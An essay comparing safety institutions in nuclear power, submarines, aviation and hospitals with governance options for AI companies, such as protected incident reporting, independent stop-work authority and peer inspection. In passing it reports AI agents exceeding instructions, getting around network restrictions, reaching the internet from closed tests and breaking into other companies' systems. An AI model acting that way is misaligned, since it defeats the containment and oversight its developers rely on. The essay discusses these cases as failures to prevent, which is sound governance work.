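In March 1979, part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Nearly the same failure had happened eighteen months earlier at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where a supervisor worked out what was wrong and prevented any damage. But according to Devanney, who blogs about nuclear power, nobody passed the lesson on to the rest of the industry.

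In December 1979, US nuclear utilities set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect their plants. *Changing Business as Usual*, a chapter of the US national commission's report on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, describes how INPO worked around 2010. A team of about 20 people inspected each site every two years. A third of them were permanent staff, a third were on loan from the industry for up to two years, and the rest came from other utilities for that one inspection. INPO matched the industry's salaries, so its inspectors knew as much as the people they inspected.

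INPO graded each site from 1 (the best) to 5. Once a year its president gathered the utilities' chief executives in a private room and told them every grade. A chief executive whose plant got a 4 had to explain why on the spot. The public never saw the grades, but the industry's mutual insurer did, and it charged the owners of better plants less. An owner who left INPO would probably have lost that insurance.

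Peer pressure didn't always work by itself. From December 1984, INPO's inspectors reported serious problems at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, where some employees slept on the job. INPO sent more inspectors and sterner letters. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator, then ordered the plant to shut down, and an INPO panel condemned the utility's plan for restarting it. The utility's leaders lost their jobs in 1988. Removing them took more than three years and a regulator that could close the plant, though the commission on the oil spill treats the case as the moment when INPO proved its power.

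David, Maude-Griffin and Rothwell (1996), in *Learning by Accident?*, used shutdowns at 47 nuclear plants from 1976 to 1991 to test whether plants became safer. Most unplanned shutdowns start with an emergency stop that puts great stress on the equipment, so each one adds a little to the risk of a serious accident. Plants ran for an average of 26 days before shutting down for any reason in the late 1970s, and 53 days in 1986–1991. Most of the fall in the risk of unplanned shutdowns came after 1985, at plants that had been among the worst. Some of those plants had probably been unlucky before and would have improved anyway, but this can't explain an improvement in the average across all 47.

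The NRC had also tightened its supervision after Three Mile Island, so we can't tell from the study how much INPO contributed. The two still work together and jointly prepared the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026). According to the American Nuclear Society's *2025 annual assessments out for U.S. reactors* (2026), the NRC put 90 of 95 reactors in its top category for 2025 and none in the lowest three.

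In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant discovered that acid had eaten almost through the reactor's steel lid, which INPO and the NRC had both missed in years of inspections. The NRC was still reviewing the plant's safety culture two years later, when it judged that the owner's efforts to improve that culture had done some good overall (NRC, 2004).

The plants' own auditors may have been weaker still. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group, followed a set of American nuclear plants from November 1996 to January 1998. Workers, NRC inspectors and equipment failures revealed more than 200 problems, but the internal auditors required by federal law found none of them. An AI company that hires internal auditors therefore can't assume that they will find much.

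### Submarines and the risk of flooding

Between 1915 and 1963 the US Navy lost about one submarine every three years to causes other than combat. The last of these was USS Thresher, which sank during a deep test dive and killed 129 people. Investigators concluded that a faulty pipe joint had flooded the engine room, and also found poor specifications, maintenance and records. Within 54 days the Navy had set up a programme called SUBSAFE, which aims only to keep water out of the hull and to make sure that a crew can recover if water gets in.

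SUBSAFE divides authority among three groups. Programme managers are responsible for a ship's cost, schedule and quality, but they can choose only from designs that a separate technical authority has approved. A manager who is running late therefore can't save time by picking a less safe design. A third group runs SUBSAFE and checks that builders and repairers have evidence for their work.

The Navy has never lost a SUBSAFE-certified submarine, according to *Reflections on safety*, an essay by a former spacecraft engineer. Kroll and colleagues count USS Scorpion, lost in 1968, as a ship that SUBSAFE covered, but according to the essay, schedule pressure had kept the Navy from certifying it. Both accounts blame haste, and Kroll and colleagues add that the Navy had cut safety work from Scorpion's overhaul to return it to service sooner. Nobody has firmly established why Scorpion sank, so we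 can't be sure that the missing work would have saved it.

Luck is unlikely to explain the record of the certified submarines. Even if better ships alone had cut losses to one every 20 years, the chance of losing none in 60 years would be only about 5%.

### Pilots who report their own mistakes

In December 1974 an airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a crew from another airline had misunderstood the same instructions and narrowly missed the mountain. They told their own company, but the warning never reached the airline whose plane later crashed.

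The FAA asked pilots to report their mistakes. Many were reluctant to confess to an agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which had no power to punish them, began collecting the reports instead. NASA removes names before sharing the reports. A pilot who reports an accidental violation within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension, though this protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents.

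Pilots, air traffic controllers and others have since sent in well over a million reports. It is hard to say how many lives these have saved. *Changing Business as Usual* reports that major airline accidents fell from 14 or 15 a year in the 1950s to four or five by 1991, while flights grew at least tenfold. Accidents per flight therefore fell roughly thirtyfold. But much of that fall came before 1976, and jet engines, better navigation and better training account for a good deal of the rest. The case for the reporting system depends less on these figures than on its ability to warn every airline about a hazard that only one crew has met.

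### Hospitals that copied aircraft carriers

In the 1980s researchers at Berkeley studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and a nuclear plant to learn why such dangerous work caused so few accidents. They called these workplaces high-reliability organisations. Staff treated small irregularities as information about the whole system, checked one another's work, and let whoever knew most make urgent decisions, whatever their rank. On a carrier, even a junior sailor could stop a landing.

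The researchers had picked organisations with good records, so they couldn't tell how much each habit helped. The sociologist Charles Perrow also argued that adding safeguards to a complex system makes it more complex and can create new ways for it to fail. Kroll and colleagues accept this danger but think a new control can help if engineers base it on an explicit model of the whole system and keep checking it against that model.

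Hospitals came closer to providing a test, because many tried to adopt these habits. Genesis Health System, which ran five hospitals in Iowa, reported that its serious safety events fell to zero over about nine years. It counted an event only if staff had departed from the accepted standard of care, so the figure depended partly on the hospitals' own judgement. A count like this can also fall because staff report fewer events, as Edmondson's study of medication errors suggests.

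In 2009 Alex Haynes and colleagues reported that deaths after surgery fell from 1.5% to 0.8% when eight hospitals around the world introduced a short surgical checklist. Ontario then required its hospitals to publish how often they used one. In 2014 David Urbach and colleagues compared more than 200,000 operations at 101 Ontario hospitals before and after the hospitals adopted checklists. Deaths had fallen only from 0.71% to 0.65%, a difference that could be due to chance, although the hospitals reported using the checklist in over 90% of operations. Surgeons may have ticked the boxes without having the conversations the checklist was meant to start, or the hospitals may already have been doing most of what was on it.

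### What the reforms relied on

The table compares the conditions behind these reforms with those at AI companies.

| Condition | In the older industries | At AI companies |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent feedback | About seven unplanned shutdowns per nuclear plant each year in the late 1970s | Frequent for misbehaving agents, absent for catastrophes |
| Agreed failures | A flooded submarine | Agreed for theft and break-ins, disputed for much else |
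| Routine work | Flights, operations, reactor maintenance | Common in security and testing, less so in research |
| Power behind the inspectors | A regulator that can close a plant, an insurer that can charge more | Some legal powers in the EU, no federal licence in the US |
| Shared losses | Reactor owners help pay for one another's accidents | A rival's accident may bring new customers |
| Time | About six years before most of the nuclear improvement, nine in Iowa | A major new model every few months |

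AI companies come closer to the first condition than they did a few years ago. Their agents now exceed instructions often enough that a company could track the number of cases per thousand hours of agent work, much as the nuclear industry tracks emergency stops. Like minor injuries at a chemical plant, these cases help predict catastrophes only if both have the same causes. That seems plausible for an agent that gets around a network restriction, but less so for a model that helps someone design a weapon.

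The Navy's SUBSAFE program covers only flooding, so its officers didn't need to agree about every danger to a submarine. AI companies could write equally strict rules for a few failures that nobody wants, such as the theft of a model's weights or an agent reaching the internet from a closed test. Such rules would be harder to write for wider risks. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Recurring points in these works are that AI is software, that it changes very quickly, and that governments don't agree about its risks as they did about those of nuclear weapons after Hiroshima. Hatz still finds the comparison useful, partly because it can show which nuclear policies would fail for AI.

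Several industries have tried to police themselves with little outside enforcement. In 2004 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) let large investment banks assess their own risks under a voluntary programme. The SEC's chairman ended the programme in 2008, during the financial crisis, and called it "fundamentally flawed". Electric utilities had a voluntary plan for storing coal ash, and in 2008 a dam in Tennessee gave way and released more than a billion gallons of it. The chemical industry set up a programme called Responsible Care after the Bhopal disaster. *Changing Business as Usual* attributes the programme's success to peer pressure, but in 2000 Andrew King and Michael Lenox found that participating companies had reduced their pollution more slowly than other chemical companies.

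American reactor owners also had a financial reason to care about one another's plants. Under the Price-Anderson Act, they must all contribute if an accident at one reactor costs more than its own insurance covers. The NRC says the utilities supported INPO because the actions of any one of them affect all the others. *Hostages of Each Other*, the political scientist Rees's history of the period, is named for this dependence. Most utilities had local monopolies in 1979, so they lost no customers by lending engineers to a struggling utility.

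AI companies depend less on one another. OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face led Anthropic to search its own records and drew more government attention to the whole industry. But when OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, its rivals kept selling their models.

A crisis doesn't guarantee that an industry will create a body like INPO. Ellis, who used to run INPO, lists among the reasons it worked a shared crisis, a strong leader from within the industry, compulsory membership, credible staff and a regulator working alongside it. After Deepwater Horizon, the national commission wanted oil companies to create a similar body outside the American Petroleum Institute, their lobbying group. Industry officials had told the commission that the institute's safety standards increasingly reflected the "lowest common denominator". But in 2011 the companies set up their safety centre inside the institute.

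AI companies have a joint body too, the Frontier Model Forum. *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* (Simpson, Ortega and Trager, 2025) argues that groups like it can do useful safety work, based on what voluntary schemes achieved in aviation and nuclear power. The forum would still need inspectors, and some penalty to back them up, before it could do what the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) does.

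### Whether AI is a special case

Kroll and colleagues think that AI developers are wrong to treat their technology as too new for established safety methods. Their best counterexample is site reliability engineering, the discipline large internet companies use to keep their services running. Engineers decide in advance how much failure they will accept. If a service should work 99.9% of the time, it can be down for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. When a team has used up that allowance, it stops adding features until the service is reliable again. Managers can overrule this, but they have to accept a formal review afterwards.

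This shows that a software company can hold back a launch for the sake of reliability, but not that it would do so because of a catastrophic risk. When a service goes down, customers notice within minutes and the company loses money, so reliability and profit mostly go together. Kroll and colleagues say that where safety conflicts with a company's interests, the pressure has to come from outside, for instance from regulation.

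They also warn against treating culture as something a company can install. In their view, a good culture makes it acceptable for the evaluator to object to a launch, but her objection will change the decision only if the company has agreed beforehand to act on such objections. Appointing an official critic may achieve little, since in experiments, people assigned to argue against a group's plan had limited influence.

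David Manheim, a researcher on AI governance, agrees that safety culture matters, because audits and standards turn into box-ticking without it, but he is less confident that AI companies can build one. Nuclear operators and airline crews learned their habits through drills and checklists for dangers they faced every day, whereas the worst AI risks are rare, lie in the future and mostly fall on other people. AI companies also took many of their norms from universities and start-ups, and they seldom hire people for their interest in safety culture. He suggests that they make up for the missing routines by building habits through red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system fail), audits and formal searches for future risks.

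Manheim made this argument before AI agents had broken into other companies' computers. Staff who run agents now see failures regularly and could practise responding to them. His point still applies to a research lead who has to judge a danger nobody has seen yet.

Some sceptics in the AI safety community think that importing burdensome procedures that don't fit a company's work would do more harm than just wasting effort. Staff would learn to skip steps, see that nothing happens, and come to regard skipping them as normal. Ontario's surgical checklists show that a procedure can spread without much visible benefit, but not that it does harm. Even these sceptics would keep some lessons from aviation, such as protecting people who report problems and training junior crew to challenge a captain.

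Some people worry that cultural change takes too long, because a hospital group that needs nine years to change its habits is a discouraging example for an AI company that expects to build far more dangerous systems within five. But a company can take just a week to change who may approve a test, which is a reason to start with authority and reporting.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because their arguments are strongest for different kinds of work. Kroll and colleagues' argument is strong when the work is containing agents or responding to alerts, because engineers can say what failure looks like and practise for it. The sceptics have a stronger case about deciding whether a new model is too dangerous to release. A checklist can ensure that the evaluator ran the test, but not that her simulated network was realistic.

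### Lessons that AI companies could use

Protected reporting depends least on the conditions that AI companies lack, because it requires no agreement about which risks matter most. An evaluator could tell a neutral body that an agent had found a way around a network restriction, and other companies could then look for the same gap. In late May 2026, OpenAI's staff noticed agents reaching the internet without permission. If other companies had heard about it then, Anthropic might have searched its test records two months earlier.

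The aviation scheme would need some changes to work for AI companies. NASA can keep a pilot anonymous among hundreds of thousands, but there are only a handful of leading AI companies, so readers could often guess where a report came from. Some details would also help attackers or competitors. The neutral body would need technical staff who can explain a weakness clearly without revealing the system it was found in. California's SB 53 protects some staff who report dangers, but it does not give companies a way to learn from one another's near misses.

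An independent authority to stop work also carries over, at least for failures that a company can define in advance. Following the Navy's example, a separate group would own the rules for containing agents. A research lead could run a dangerous test only in a set-up that this group had approved, and could not waive the rules even if the test was late. OpenAI's rule about pausing when there is a serious alert is a step in this direction, because it sets out beforehand what staff should do.

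Hatz reviewed proposals to borrow a principle from nuclear regulation for launch decisions, requiring the developer to show that certain risks are below a set limit. This moves the burden of proof to the developer, but an AI company would often have to rely on contested tests, so the group with the authority to stop a launch would still be making a judgement. That group would also belong to a company with investors and competitors, which the Navy's technical authority does not have to worry about.

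Peer inspection would be the hardest lesson to apply. INPO borrows staff from one utility to inspect another, but OpenAI would be very unlikely to let Anthropic's researchers watch it train a model. Permanent inspectors could do this work instead. They could begin with containment, incident response and how warnings are passed on within the company, which reveal fewer secrets than training methods do. The commission on the oil spill thought oil companies might need assurances that sharing safety information wouldn't break competition law, and AI companies might need them too.

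The embedded evaluators that OpenAI and Anthropic have promised could become inspectors of this kind if they examined several companies by the same standard. They would also need someone to act on a bad grade, as the regulator and the insurer do for nuclear plants. A government could arrange this by requiring a licence for the most capable models or making their developers carry insurance. Until then, a chief executive who receives a bad grade can promise to improve and launch the model anyway.
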